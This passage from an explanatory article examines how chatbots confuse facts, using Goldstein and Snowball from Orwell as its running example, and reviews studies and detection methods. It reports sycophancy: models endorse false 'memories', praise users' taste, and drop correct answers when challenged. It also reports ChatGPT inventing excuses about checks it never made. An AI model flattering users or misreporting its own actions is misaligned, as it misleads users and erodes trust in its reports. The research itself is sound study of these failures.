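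Newer models seem to have improved more at reasoning about history than at recalling its details. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) introduces ProHist-Bench, a set of tasks based on the Chinese imperial examination, and compares leading models with about 20 history professors and doctoral students. The models were competitive at historical reasoning and at writing the policy essays the examination required. But they were far worse at answering factual questions and explaining historical terms than historians who could consult reference works. Some of that gap must reflect the value of looking things up, which is a reason to prefer retrieval for names and dates.

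These tests still have gaps. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026), based on the Polish school-leaving examination, points out that global history benchmarks have neglected what schools teach outside the English-speaking world. *Reasoning4Sciences* adds that nobody has systematically compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on historical tasks. The closest comparison is Hu and colleagues' test on similar scientists, where extra reasoning made a large difference to only two of the four models.

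### When the plot stands for history

*Animal Farm* combines the two subjects, because its events stand for episodes in the Russian Revolution and Soviet rule. The correspondence is close enough to explain the book but breaks down in the details:

| In *Animal Farm* | In history | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Napoleon's dogs chase Snowball off the farm | Stalin expels Trotsky from the Soviet Union in 1929 | An agent of Stalin kills Trotsky in Mexico in 1940, but the novel never reveals what happens to Snowball |
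| Napoleon sells timber to Frederick, a neighbouring farmer | Stalin makes a pact with Hitler in 1939 | The pact secretly divides eastern Europe, but Napoleon and Frederick divide no land |
| Animals confess to plotting with Snowball, and the dogs kill them | Defendants at the Moscow trials of 1936–38 confess to plotting with Trotsky | The trials condemn several leaders of the Revolution, but the novel's victims include hens and sheep |
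| Frederick's men blow up the windmill | Germany invades the Soviet Union in 1941 | The war lasts almost four years, but the animals drive Frederick out the same day |

Wherever Animal Farm differs from Soviet history, a chatbot can report the history as plot. The two replies described here are hypothetical. A chatbot asked what becomes of Snowball might say that Napoleon sends an agent to murder him in exile. This happened to Trotsky, and it suits Napoleon's character, but it doesn't happen in the novel. Asked about Napoleon's deal with Frederick, the chatbot might say that the two secretly agree to divide Foxwood, the farm next door. In the book, Frederick pays for timber with forged banknotes and then attacks. A reader who remembers this betrayal could easily believe the invented agreement too.

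Chatbots can get the order of events wrong in the same way. In his preface to the 1947 Ukrainian edition of *Animal Farm*, Orwell explained that he had taken episodes from the history of the Russian Revolution but changed their order. A chatbot that arranges the plot by the dates of the Soviet events could therefore get every episode right but put them in the wrong order.

Allegory differs from the Spock example because much of the writing that connects the novel to the history is correct. "Snowball represents Trotsky", for example, is good criticism that students of *Animal Farm* often read. When Chang and colleagues searched the web for phrases from copyrighted novels, the most common results included the study sites Course Hero, Quizlet and LitCharts. If models learn about *Animal Farm* from pages like these, their training text will often describe the plot and its historical meaning in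 the same paragraph. Like essays that compare Orwell's two novels, such pages could teach a model either to separate the plot from the history or to merge them.

The allegory also makes Trotsky a second tempting wrong answer to the running question, since both exiles resemble him and he fits the description as well as Goldstein does. A teacher might give a chatbot some credit for answering "Trotsky", because he is the person behind the character. But like Goldstein, he isn't in *Animal Farm*, so a student who copies his name into a plot summary will have made a mistake.

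## What happens when a user states or challenges a wrong fact

A reader who knows *Animal Farm* can catch some of a chatbot's mistakes without looking anything up. A first name and surname, as in Emmanuel Goldstein, would be odd for one of Orwell's pigs, and a telescreen would be out of place in the barn. Dates can also contradict each other, as in the reply about *Tom Sawyer*, which said *Animal Farm* was published the year before Orwell finished it. The reader can also ask about the same character in two ways. Napoleon drives off the character who planned the windmill, so if a chatbot names Goldstein as the exile and Snowball as the planner, at least one answer is wrong.

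These checks miss many errors. A chatbot that answers "Goldstein" to both questions is consistent. If it says that Napoleon had Snowball murdered in exile, the reply looks plausible, and only someone who remembers how the book ends will notice the mistake.

### Doubting, checking and relying

In an article in *Current Opinion in Psychology*, Laura O'Laughlin, Simon Blanchard and Aaron Garvey review research on how consumers deal with false answers from chatbots. According to a summary by Analysis Group (2026), the consulting firm where O'Laughlin works, they distinguish between skepticism, verification and reliance, which they argue researchers often confuse. Skepticism means recognising that a reply is wrong or may need checking, verification means checking it against another source, and reliance means using it in a decision. A student might doubt that Goldstein is in *Animal Farm* and still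 copy the name into an essay because the deadline is close.

The article reviews other people's research on tasks such as getting health advice or choosing a product. *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* (Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, 2024) reports an experiment in which participants took a difficult quiz with help from a fallible chatbot that was either polite or neutral in tone. Those with the polite chatbot were less susceptible to its errors. Because the quiz was difficult, the result probably applies better to people who don't know the answer than to a reader who has just finished the novel.

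### How users raise an error

For a master's thesis at Radboud University, Erdal (2025), in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, studied what people do once they have noticed a mistake. The conversations come from WildChat, a public collection of about a million exchanges with ChatGPT from April 2023 to April 2024. Erdal found 24 in which the user kept returning to a factual error, and analysed six of them closely. The thesis identifies four practices:

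| What the user does | Example | How ChatGPT responded |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the chatbot ("counterinforming") | "isn't it 8758 not 11195?", about an asteroid's number | Apologised and agreed |
| Asks for something the user already knows ("known answer request") | Asks for the full text of a page, having seen that a quotation isn't on it | Gave a longer version of the false quotation |
| Suggests a reason for the error ("ascriptive B-event question") | "did you hallucinate?" | Denied it and blamed "an error in the information provided" |
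| Complains | Objects after three broken links to a laptop support page | Apologised and said the link may have changed since it "last checked" |

ChatGPT had never checked the link. Erdal calls this "performative accountability": when the user asks for an explanation, the model produces text that resembles one, although it has no memory of why it gave the earlier answer. In the conversation about the asteroid, ChatGPT eventually suggested that it might have "conflated two separate pieces of information". That may be true, but the chatbot's statement isn't evidence for it.

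Telling a chatbot that its answer was wrong, without giving the right one, didn't help much either. One user quoted a hymn, and ChatGPT gave the wrong title. The user twice replied that this was wrong, and ChatGPT gave two more wrong titles, each as confidently as the first. When the user supplied the correct title, "Babylon is Fallen", ChatGPT said that the quoted words came from a different hymn.

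Erdal selected only conversations in which people noticed errors, and found 19 of the 24 by searching for ones in which ChatGPT apologised twice in a row. These conversations therefore can't show how often people notice errors or how often chatbots apologise. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Many current chatbots can search the web, which should make broken links and false quotations less common.

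### When the false statement is in the prompt

Sometimes the user mixes up the books. The model's answer can then follow either the prompt or what the model learned in training. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested which one models follow. One prompt, for example, states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. The answer "Warsaw" shows that the model used its parametric knowledge, and "London" shows that it followed the prompt. They tested 31 open models with between 124 million and 32 billion weights, using 47,299 prompts about capitals, 500 about who wrote particular books, and between 193 and 532 on each of four other topics: athletes' sports, company headquarters, company founders and official languages.

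On average, the models gave the remembered answer to 30% of the prompts about capitals and 18% of those about authors. Larger models relied on memory more, with a correlation of 0.81 between model size and remembered answers about books. This is partly because larger models store more facts. The GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models couldn't name the authors even when the prompt contained no false statement, so they had no remembered answer to give.

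Several changes to the prompt made the false answer more likely. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 models followed it more often, by a median of 19 percentage points. Repeating the falsehood also had this effect. In the Pythia models, stating it twice was enough for the false capital to beat the real one 85–97% of the time.

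The wording of the question mattered even more in some models. With a false statement in the prompt, Qwen3-14B never preferred the real capital in a plain question-and-answer format, but it did 95% of the time when the prompt ended with a phrase like "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

Even denying a false answer could make a model more likely to favor it. The smallest Pythia model preferred the false capital 97% of the time when the prompt said that this city was *not* the capital. In the largest one, however, the denial reduced the preference for the false capital from 51% to 9%. Writing "I know it isn't Goldstein" is therefore probably safe with a large model, although it still introduces the name.

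Fouilhé and colleagues found no single rule for whether a model follows the prompt or its memory. Later training made Ministral's instruction-following models rely more on memory for authors, by 38 points on average, but reduced Qwen3's reliance by 11. The prompts were bare text for the model to complete, with no chat format, and the main test allowed only ten tokens for the answer, which left reasoning models no room to reason. Following the prompt is sometimes correct, such as when a user mentions an election held after the model's training ended.

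### False memories of films and novels

In ordinary conversation, people are more likely to state a false fact as a fond memory than as a bare assertion. Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, built a test around this called HAUNT (Hallucination Audit Under Nudge Trial), which covers 1,000 highly rated films and the 1,000 most downloaded novels on Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly out-of-copyright books. Orwell's two novels are still in copyright in the United States, so the test probably doesn't include them.

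The test has three steps:

1. The model writes two true statements and two lies about each film or novel.
2. It receives the statements again without the labels, and marks each one true or false or says that it doesn't know.
3. In a chat about the work, the user names two favourite scenes, which are the model's own two lies.

Some of the lies were conflations. In DeepSeek's lie about *The Dark Knight Rises*, the Joker, the villain of the previous film, joins forces with Bane.

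Dutta and colleagues also ran a simpler test on the films. The user asked "what about the scene with the Hitler reference?" and then insisted in a second message that there was one. Only 11.6% of the films mention Hitler by name in their dialogue. The table gives the results for the five main models. The first two columns exclude "I don't know" replies.

| Model | Own statements marked correctly, novels | Own statements marked correctly, films | Agreed with own lies about films | Confirmed a Hitler reference, first message | Confirmed it by the second message |
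|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 93% | 93% | Very few | 7.8% | 9.2% |
| Grok 4 | 97% | 97% | 11.2% | 34.1% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5 | 97% | 99% | 13.3% | 46.1% | 67.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 94% | 58.7% | 50.0% | 55.7% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 91% | 92% | 64.6% | 58.5% | 77.3% |

Gemini and DeepSeek correctly judged more than nine in ten of their own statements true or false when asked directly, but agreed with more than half of the false ones when a user recalled them fondly. They often praised the user's taste as well. DeepSeek called a failed escape that never happens in *The Shawshank Redemption* "a gut-wrenching, underrated moment". Results for novels were similar. DeepSeek and Gemini often agreed with false statements, while Claude resisted them even better than it did for films. The researchers suggest this is because Project Gutenberg's books are so common in training data.

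GPT-5 was unusual in rejecting most of its own lies but confirming a Hitler reference in two-thirds of the films. This is probably because a lie about the plot contradicts something the model learned, while a passing mention of Hitler does not. Similarly, a chatbot might deny that Goldstein is exiled from the farm, because Snowball has that role, but accept that Squealer mentions Goldstein in a speech.

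Some of Claude's resistance to false memories seems to be a general reluctance to confirm this kind of scene. Opus 4 confirmed a reference in only about 30% of the films that do contain one, compared with 89% for GPT-5, so it would often have denied a user's correct memory too.

Dutta and colleagues had no independent record of which statements were true, so if a model wrongly labelled a real scene as a lie and then agreed with the user, the test counted a correct reply as a failure. Another language model judged the replies and agreed well with human raters on a sample of 100. All five models were more than a year old by December 2026, so the ranking may no longer hold.

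### "Are you sure?"

A user can also persuade a model to abandon a correct answer. Researchers treat this as a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the user. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a neutral "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, while a false counter-claim changed 15–34%. So it matters whether the challenge contains an alternative answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) criticizes the SycEval benchmark for comparing a challenge that names an answer with one that doesn't.

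In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated the two parts of a challenge more carefully, using short factual questions and mostly small open models. Some follow-ups only repeated the question, agreed with the model or called the answer wrong, while others named a right or wrong answer. Naming the right answer fixed at least four times as many errors as repeating the question or agreeing did. Naming a plausible wrong answer turned many correct answers into errors.

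Tran then took 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B still got wrong after a second attempt:

| What the user tried next | Errors fixed |
|---|---|
| Asking again, up to the fifth turn | 2 of 81 |
| Asking in a new chat | 0 of 81 |
| Offering the option to abstain | 0 of 81 |
| Stating the right answer | 75–95%, depending on the wording |

When allowed to abstain, the model declined to answer 94% of these questions, but it also declined 62% of the questions it had been getting right.

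A user who replies "Isn't it Snowball?" will probably get the right answer, but the chatbot's agreement doesn't confirm it, because the chatbot might also have agreed if the user had suggested Squealer.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, reached a more favourable view of the bare challenge. Lee gave four small open models multiple-choice questions, told them "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and limited the length of the reply. With at most 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%. Whether a challenge helps overall depends on these two rates and on how often the model was right to begin with:

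change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

Here a is the original accuracy, c is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and k is the share of right answers that it abandons. For Qwen3-4B with long replies, a was 0.66, so the change in accuracy was 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, a gain of 5.7 points. The gain disappears when a reaches c/(c + k), which is 76% in this case.

If the model answered 95% of questions about famous novels correctly, asking "Are you sure?" after every answer would lower its accuracy by about 11 points at the same rates. But the rates change with the material. On an easier set of science questions, Qwen3-4B abandoned only 3.6% of its right answers, and challenging it raised its accuracy from 86% to 90%.

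A bare challenge fixed many errors for Lee and almost none for Tran. One reason may be that Lee's multiple-choice questions included the right answer, so the model only had to recognise it, whereas Tran's questions required the model to recall it. When asking the model to try again, Tran also told it to reply briefly and not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong. Lee's results suggest that short replies hide a good deal of self-correction. The question about *Animal Farm* requires recall, as Tran's did, but a chatbot user can let the model reply at any length.

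An apology does not reliably show whether a model has changed its answer. OLMo-2 7B opened about 80% of its replies to Lee's challenge by conceding to the user, but abandoned only a fifth of its right answers on the same questions. A model can also change its answer each time it apologises. Erdal retells an experiment by Pütz and Esposito in which ChatGPT said that 9791 is not a prime number. When asked whether it was sure, it apologised and correctly said that 9791 is prime. When asked again, it apologised and went back to its first answer.

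Reasoning only partly solves the problem. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested three models by telling them a user's mistaken belief. With reasoning switched on, all three were less likely to switch from a correct answer to an uncertain one, but more likely to adopt the user's mistake if they had been uncertain at first.

### How an early mistake carries forward

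A chatbot's own errors can mislead it much as a user's can. At every turn, the software feeds the whole conversation back into the model, including the model's earlier replies. Once the chatbot has written that Goldstein was driven off the farm, that sentence becomes part of the input for every later reply. If the user then asks why he left, the chatbot will most naturally give a reason, which adds another statement that puts Goldstein on the farm. This build-up is called snowballing. The Pythia models' response to a repeated falsehood suggests how strong the effect could be, although in that experiment the researchers, not the models, had written the false sentence.

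In one of Erdal's conversations, ChatGPT misdescribed a court case again after the user corrected it. The user had asked about *Nancy B. v. Hôtel-Dieu de Québec*, a Canadian case about a lucid patient who chose to have her respirator disconnected. ChatGPT first described a woman sterilised without her consent. In a new chat, it described a 17-year-old whose parents refused her blood transfusions. After a correction, it changed the patient to a woman in a vegetative state whose husband wanted to remove her feeding tube against her parents' wishes. Those details closely match the American case of Terri Schiavo, so ChatGPT may have conflated the two.

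The user corrected ChatGPT again, without success, and then pasted in 175 words from a reliable account, in which Nancy B.'s family had come to accept her decision. ChatGPT's next summary was accurate. But when the user asked for a paragraph on the moral issues, ChatGPT repeated the false claim from its earlier versions that the parents opposed their daughter's decision.

The earlier replies may have caused this, since they were still in the input. But ChatGPT might have invented the family dispute without them, because such disputes are common in writing about the right to die. Running the same request with and without the false replies would help distinguish between the two explanations. The user eventually asked for a version without the family, and got one.

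Starting a new chat removes the earlier text but doesn't change what the model learned in training. This user got a different wrong story in the second chat, which at least exposed the problem. In Tran's experiment, none of the 81 persistent errors went away.

### Questions that expose the error

Suppose a user asks which exiled rival is blamed for sabotage in *Animal Farm*, and the chatbot answers "Emmanuel Goldstein". The user suspects a mistake but can't remember the right name. The table compares five ways to continue, with invented replies.

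| The user's next question | A possible reply | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | An apology, and the name Squealer | The answer is unstable, but neither name is reliable |
| "Isn't it Napoleon?" | "Yes, you're right" | Almost nothing, because the user supplied the name |
| "What happens in the scene where he is driven out?" | Napoleon's dogs chase him off the farm after a debate about the windmill | Which scene to look up in the book |
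| In a new chat: "Who are the main characters in *Animal Farm*, and what happens to each?" | A list that includes Snowball's exile but not Goldstein | The first answer doesn't fit the cast |
| In a new chat: "Which book is Emmanuel Goldstein in?" | *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | Where the wrong name came from |

The last three questions don't suggest Snowball, so if his name comes up, it came from the model. The final one mentions Goldstein but doesn't say he belongs in *Animal Farm*. The two questions in a new chat keep the original mistake out of the input and ask for different facts from the question the model got wrong. This may work, since when Hu and colleagues' models confused two similar scientists, they had often answered separate questions about each one correctly.

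The user has to ask about the scene in the original chat, where "he" means Goldstein. The chatbot might describe the hatred of Goldstein in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* or make up a scene, and either answer would be informative to someone with the novel at hand. If it describes the dogs instead, the user can find them chasing Snowball in chapter 5 of *Animal Farm*.

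## How software detects confused facts

A reader who doubts that Goldstein is in *Animal Farm* can ask the chatbot again or look up the answer. Software can do both automatically. If it has access to the model's hidden states, it can also search them for signs of an error.

### Comparing repeated answers

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, has the chatbot answer the same prompt several more times, with some randomness, and compares each sentence of the original reply with the new answers. In one version, a second model estimates how strongly each new answer contradicts the sentence, and the sentence's score is the average of these estimates.

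Suppose a reply says in one sentence that Emmanuel Goldstein is the exiled rival, and in the next that dogs chase the rival off the farm. If six of ten new answers name Snowball instead and all ten mention the dogs, the Goldstein sentence scores about 0.6 and the dog sentence close to 0. The software can then highlight only the suspect sentence.

Semantic entropy, from Lorenz Kuhn, Sebastian Farquhar and others, gives one score for the whole question. The software samples several answers and groups them by meaning, putting two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other. "Snowball" and "It's Snowball" therefore count as one answer, although the words differ. In its simplest form, the score is:

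H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

p(c) is the share of answers in cluster c, and the sum runs over all the clusters. The table shows this calculation for ten answers to the question about *Animal Farm*.

| Ten sampled answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Goldstein | −1 × ln 1 | 0 |
| 10 Snowball | −1 × ln 1 | 0 |
| 5 Goldstein, 5 Snowball | −2 × 0.5 × ln 0.5 = ln 2 | 0.69 |
| 7 Goldstein, 3 Snowball | −0.7 × ln 0.7 − 0.3 × ln 0.3 | 0.61 |
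| 3 Goldstein, 7 Snowball | −0.3 × ln 0.3 − 0.7 × ln 0.7 | 0.61 |
| 4 Goldstein, 3 Squealer, 3 Boxer | −0.4 × ln 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 × ln 0.3 | 1.09 |

Software that flags every answer with an entropy above 0.5 will catch a model that switches between the two exiles but miss one that names Goldstein ten times out of ten, because a model that always names Snowball gets the same score. The formula also ignores which answer is in the majority, so a high score is a reason to check the answer but doesn't help in choosing a better one.

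### Errors that never vary

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this blind spot matters. For each question a model had answered wrongly, they sampled 15 more answers and called the error self-consistent if all 16 meant the same thing. They tested detectors on self-consistent errors and on errors that varied, mixing each kind with an equal number of right answers. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36–0.54 on self-consistent ones, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

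Semantic entropy was bound to do badly in this test because the researchers had selected errors that stayed the same across samples. It could even do worse than guessing, since some correct answers varied and so looked more suspect than the wrong ones. Tan and colleagues found a more worrying pattern when they compared nine models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. On science questions, errors that varied became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Sampling would therefore miss a larger share of a large model's remaining mistakes.

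Recent models still make such errors. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) studied words that a document defines in its own way. One distribution contract, for example, uses "Trademarks" to mean only the names listed in an exhibit. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. A model given only that clause may assume that it also covers a similar name missing from the list. This resembles conflation because a familiar meaning replaces the one that applies.

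For their main test, Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group and wrote 761 multiple-choice questions about them. Without the definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 wrong. When they asked each of those questions ten more times, the model repeated its wrong answer all ten times on 93 of them (41%). A majority vote among the ten answers still left 142 wrong.

On the questions about redefined common words, which caused the most errors, the entropy of the votes had an AUROC of 0.56. Asking the model how confident it was gave a lower AUROC of 0.46. Both figures might differ for open-ended questions, because a multiple-choice format limits how much the answers can vary.

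Wu and Xiao then compared two ways of supplying the missing meaning. The definition from the source corrected 209 of the errors and made 6 right answers wrong, which raised accuracy from 70% to 97%. An explanation the model wrote from its own knowledge corrected 86 errors and made 79 right answers wrong, so accuracy hardly changed. By analogy, having a chatbot summarise *Animal Farm* from memory before it checks its answer may not help much if its memory of the book is faulty.

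### Reading the hidden state

A hidden-state detector, usually called a probe, is a small classifier that takes a model's hidden states as its input. To train one, researchers collect many of a model's replies, label the words that are wrong, and record the hidden state at each token. The simplest probe then learns one weight for each number in the hidden state:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns the total into a probability that the token is part of an error. With invented figures, a total of −2 at "Snowball" gives a probability of 0.12, while a total of 1.5 at the end of "Goldstein" gives 0.82. The calculation is quick enough to run on every token as the model writes.

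In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues trained probes on Llama 2 13B for three tasks, one of which was conversation based on a supplied sentence. In one example, the sentence explained that three consecutive strikes in bowling are a "turkey", and the model replied that a turkey takes four. The probes did better than an expert human annotator at deciding whether a reply contained any error. But they did poorly on tasks other than the one they were trained on, and probes trained on errors that people had inserted did poorly on errors the model made itself.

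These probes also look for departures from a supplied text, so they can flag a true statement that the text doesn't support. The closest match for closed-book answers is *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), by Obeso, Arditi and colleagues. They asked models for long, detailed answers about people, court cases and other subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date and citation and labelled it as supported or not. The researchers trained probes on these labels and scored each item by the token the probe rated most likely to be wrong, because often only part of an item is wrong, such as the last two digits of a birth year.

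The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B on three sets of questions. The stronger probe also makes small adjustments to the language model, which can slightly change its answers.

| Method | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Short trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Stronger probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

These scores are good, but the probes still make many mistakes. When the stronger probe's threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 10% of correct names, it catches 72% of the false ones in long factual answers. If an answer contained 80 correct names and 20 false ones, the probe would flag about 14 of the false names and 8 of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues also had the software stop and answer "I don't know" whenever a probe's score was too high. Reducing errors by a useful amount this way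 also eliminated about half of the model's correct answers.

The labels are imperfect. When the researchers planted 904 errors in Wikipedia text, Claude found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the names they had not changed.

Probes may also miss conflation. Obeso and colleagues designed their labels for false names, and they point out that many errors instead assert a false relation between real things. Emmanuel Goldstein is a real character in a real novel, so a probe trained only to spot made-up names might not flag his name. For trivia questions, however, the researchers labelled every wrong answer as an error, and wrong answers are often real names. A probe trained partly on such examples could learn to flag "Goldstein" when it is the wrong answer to a direct question.

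A probe that works on other questions may not work on questions about novels. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) notes that probes trained on one benchmark often fail on others. One reason it discusses is that right and wrong answers can differ in length or phrasing, so a probe may learn to detect those differences instead of the errors.

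### Using a second model

Probes did better than semantic entropy on Tan and colleagues' self-consistent errors, with an AUROC of 0.75–0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same set. That was still lower than their 0.86–0.96 on errors that varied. To improve on it, the researchers passed each answer through a second language model, trained another probe on that model's hidden states, and combined the two scores:

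score = (1 − λ) × (first model's probe) + λ × (second model's probe)

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, was set to the value that worked best on a separate set of questions. Adding the second model raised AUROC on self-consistent errors to 0.81–0.93. When a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model checked a 7-billion-parameter one, the best λ was 1, so the smaller model's hidden states added nothing.

The method relies on the two models making different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. But Wu and Xiao found far more overlap. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered wrongly on 78% of the invented-vocabulary questions that GPT-6-astra got wrong, compared with the 29% expected if the models' errors were independent. Their questions used words whose ordinary meaning could mislead any model. If chatbots name Goldstein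 because writing about Orwell links him strongly with exile, a second model may have learned the same link.

### Checking each claim against evidence

Claim checkers compare a model's statements with outside sources. FActScore, a 2023 method, splits a reply into separate statements, or atomic facts, and calculates the share supported by a source such as Wikipedia. Sadeq and colleagues scored role-play in much the same way, but used a script as the source. SAFE, from 2024, follows the same steps as FActScore but finds evidence through web search. MiniCheck covers only the last step, using a small model to estimate whether a given document supports a claim.

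Suppose a chatbot writes: "In *Animal Farm*, Napoleon takes over the farm. His rival, Emmanuel Goldstein, flees from his dogs and later gets the blame for sabotage." A checker with a good plot summary could produce this result:

| Atomic fact | Verdict |
|---|---|
| In *Animal Farm*, Napoleon takes over the farm | Supported |
| In *Animal Farm*, Napoleon's rival is Emmanuel Goldstein | Not supported |
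| In *Animal Farm*, Goldstein flees from Napoleon's dogs | Not supported |
| In *Animal Farm*, Goldstein gets the blame for sabotage | Not supported |

The reply scores 1/4, or 25%, although it contains only one confusion. Every statement that uses the wrong name counts as a separate error, so the score exaggerates how much of the plot the chatbot got wrong.

Splitting a reply into separate claims can hide a conflation, so each claim has to include the book's title. In the chatbot's reply, the title appears only in the first sentence. If the software shortens the last claim to "Emmanuel Goldstein gets the blame for sabotage", a search will probably return a page about *Nineteen Eighty-Four* that supports the claim, and the checker would then approve the mistake.

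Checking is also slow. Obeso and colleagues point out that a single sentence may yield dozens of claims, each of which needs several searches and calls to a language model. The delay is acceptable for reviewing a finished article but not for a chatbot that has to reply within seconds.

### The contest on similar scientists

Hu and colleagues compared all three kinds of detector on Scientist QA, their test of whether models can tell two similar scientists apart. Llama 3.1 8B answered the questions, and each detector's task was to rank the model's wrong answers as more suspect than its right ones. The last column covers only questions where the researchers confirmed that the model had learned the deciding fact about each scientist.

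| Detector | Information used | AUROC, all questions | AUROC, both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Repeated answers | 0.528 | 0.518 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Repeated answers | 0.580 | 0.593 |
| SAPLMA, the best probe on all questions | Hidden states | 0.657 | 0.671 |
| A second probe | Hidden states | 0.646 | 0.730 |
| MiniCheck, one candidate | The chosen scientist's profile | 0.809 | 0.717 |
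| MiniCheck, both candidates | Both profiles | 0.987 | 0.926 |

Semantic entropy was barely better than guessing. On ordinary trivia questions answered by the same model, Obeso and colleagues measured 0.91 for semantic entropy and 0.92 for their simple probe. The two studies differ in other ways, but the gap is large enough to suggest that mix-ups between similar entities are unusually hard to detect from the model alone.

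Models' own statements of confidence weren't reliable either. In a separate measurement, DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning gave an average confidence of 85 out of 100 whether it chose the right scientist or the wrong one. Gemini 3.1 Pro with low thinking did better, averaging 97 for right answers and 76 for wrong ones.

Adding the second profile raised MiniCheck's score from 0.809 to 0.987, probably because most of each description fits both scientists, so even the wrong scientist's profile supports nearly all of it. The right scientist's profile may not support all of it either, because the deciding fact is often something the person never did, and a list of awards doesn't usually include those the person didn't win.

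Invented support scores for two questions show why comparison helps:

| | Support from the chosen scientist's profile | Support from the other profile | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose wrongly | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| The model chose rightly | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.3 |

The wrong answer appears better supported than the right one when judged only by the chosen scientist's profile. Subtracting the other profile's score ranks them correctly. The same reasoning applies to Orwell's characters. Goldstein's entry in a guide to *Nineteen Eighty-Four* matches most of the question, but Snowball's entry also matches the book title in the question.

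The comparison was unequal, however, because the questions came from these same profiles. A checker given both profiles had the information it needed to work out the answer, while the other detectors had only what they could get from Llama. Hu and colleagues warn against comparing the scores directly. Their result shows how much good evidence helps, but not that MiniCheck is a better algorithm than semantic entropy. A fairer test would require the checker to find its own evidence.

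A checker outside the laboratory would also have to identify the second candidate. Scientist QA supplies two names, one of which is always right. If a user asks an open question about *Animal Farm* and gets the answer "Goldstein", the software would first need to look up the novel's characters and find Snowball among them. Checking only the given answer may not be enough, because on questions where Llama knew both facts, checking only the chosen scientist's profile was no better than the best probe.

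### Pronouns, opinions and earlier messages

Conversation makes claims harder to extract. *DialFact* (2021) found that fact-checking models trained on other kinds of text did poorly on dialogue. Suppose a user mentions *Animal Farm* and, two messages later, asks who the exile is. The chatbot answers, "That's Emmanuel Goldstein. He's the most tragic figure in the book, and the leader blames him for sabotage." A checker faces several problems in this short reply:

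- "He" and "the book" mean nothing without the rest of the conversation, so the software has to replace them with "Goldstein" and "*Animal Farm*".
- "The most tragic figure" is an opinion. The checker should leave it alone, but it sits in the same sentence as a factual claim.
- The title is in the user's message and the name is in the chatbot's. A checker that sees only the reply might assume that "the book" is *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and find nothing wrong.

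Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built *FineDialFact*, a benchmark for checking the individual claims in a reply. They took conversations about subjects such as films, books and sport, had language models write some of the replies, and used another model to split the replies into single claims. Human annotators then compared each of 1,000 claims with Wikipedia and the conversation so far. They marked 381 as supported, 97 as refuted and 522 as lacking enough information. The instructions for the models being tested also put opinions, questions and unclear statements in this last category, so it includes both claims that can't be settled from Wikipedia and remarks that can't be checked at all.

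The best model, GPT-4o with worked examples in its prompt, had an F1 score of 0.86 on one set of conversations and 0.75 on the other, HybriDialogue. In the published version of *FineDialFact*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) give the best HybriDialogue score as 0.74. Only 55 of the 500 HybriDialogue claims were false, so the score is based on few examples of false claims.

Models and annotators disagree partly about how strict to be. One reply gave the capacity of the Stade de France as 80,000, and the annotators marked the claim as refuted because Wikipedia's figure was 80,698. One model accepted the claim as reasonable rounding when its prompt included worked examples, but rejected it without them. Many readers would accept it too. Placing Goldstein in *Animal Farm*, however, is an error under either a strict or a lenient standard.

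Splitting can also go wrong. In a sample of 100 replies, annotators rated the quality of the splits at 0.88 out of 1 on average. In one bad case, the software broke a list of television channels into fragments such as "BBC One Scotland", which can't be true or false.

Other benchmarks cover whole conversations. *DiaHalu* (2024) describes itself as the first dedicated benchmark for dialogue-level hallucinations. According to Chen and colleagues, it showed that errors tend to accumulate over several turns instead of being corrected. *HalluDial* (2024) requires a detector to locate and explain errors as well as detect them.

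### Finding the wrong name

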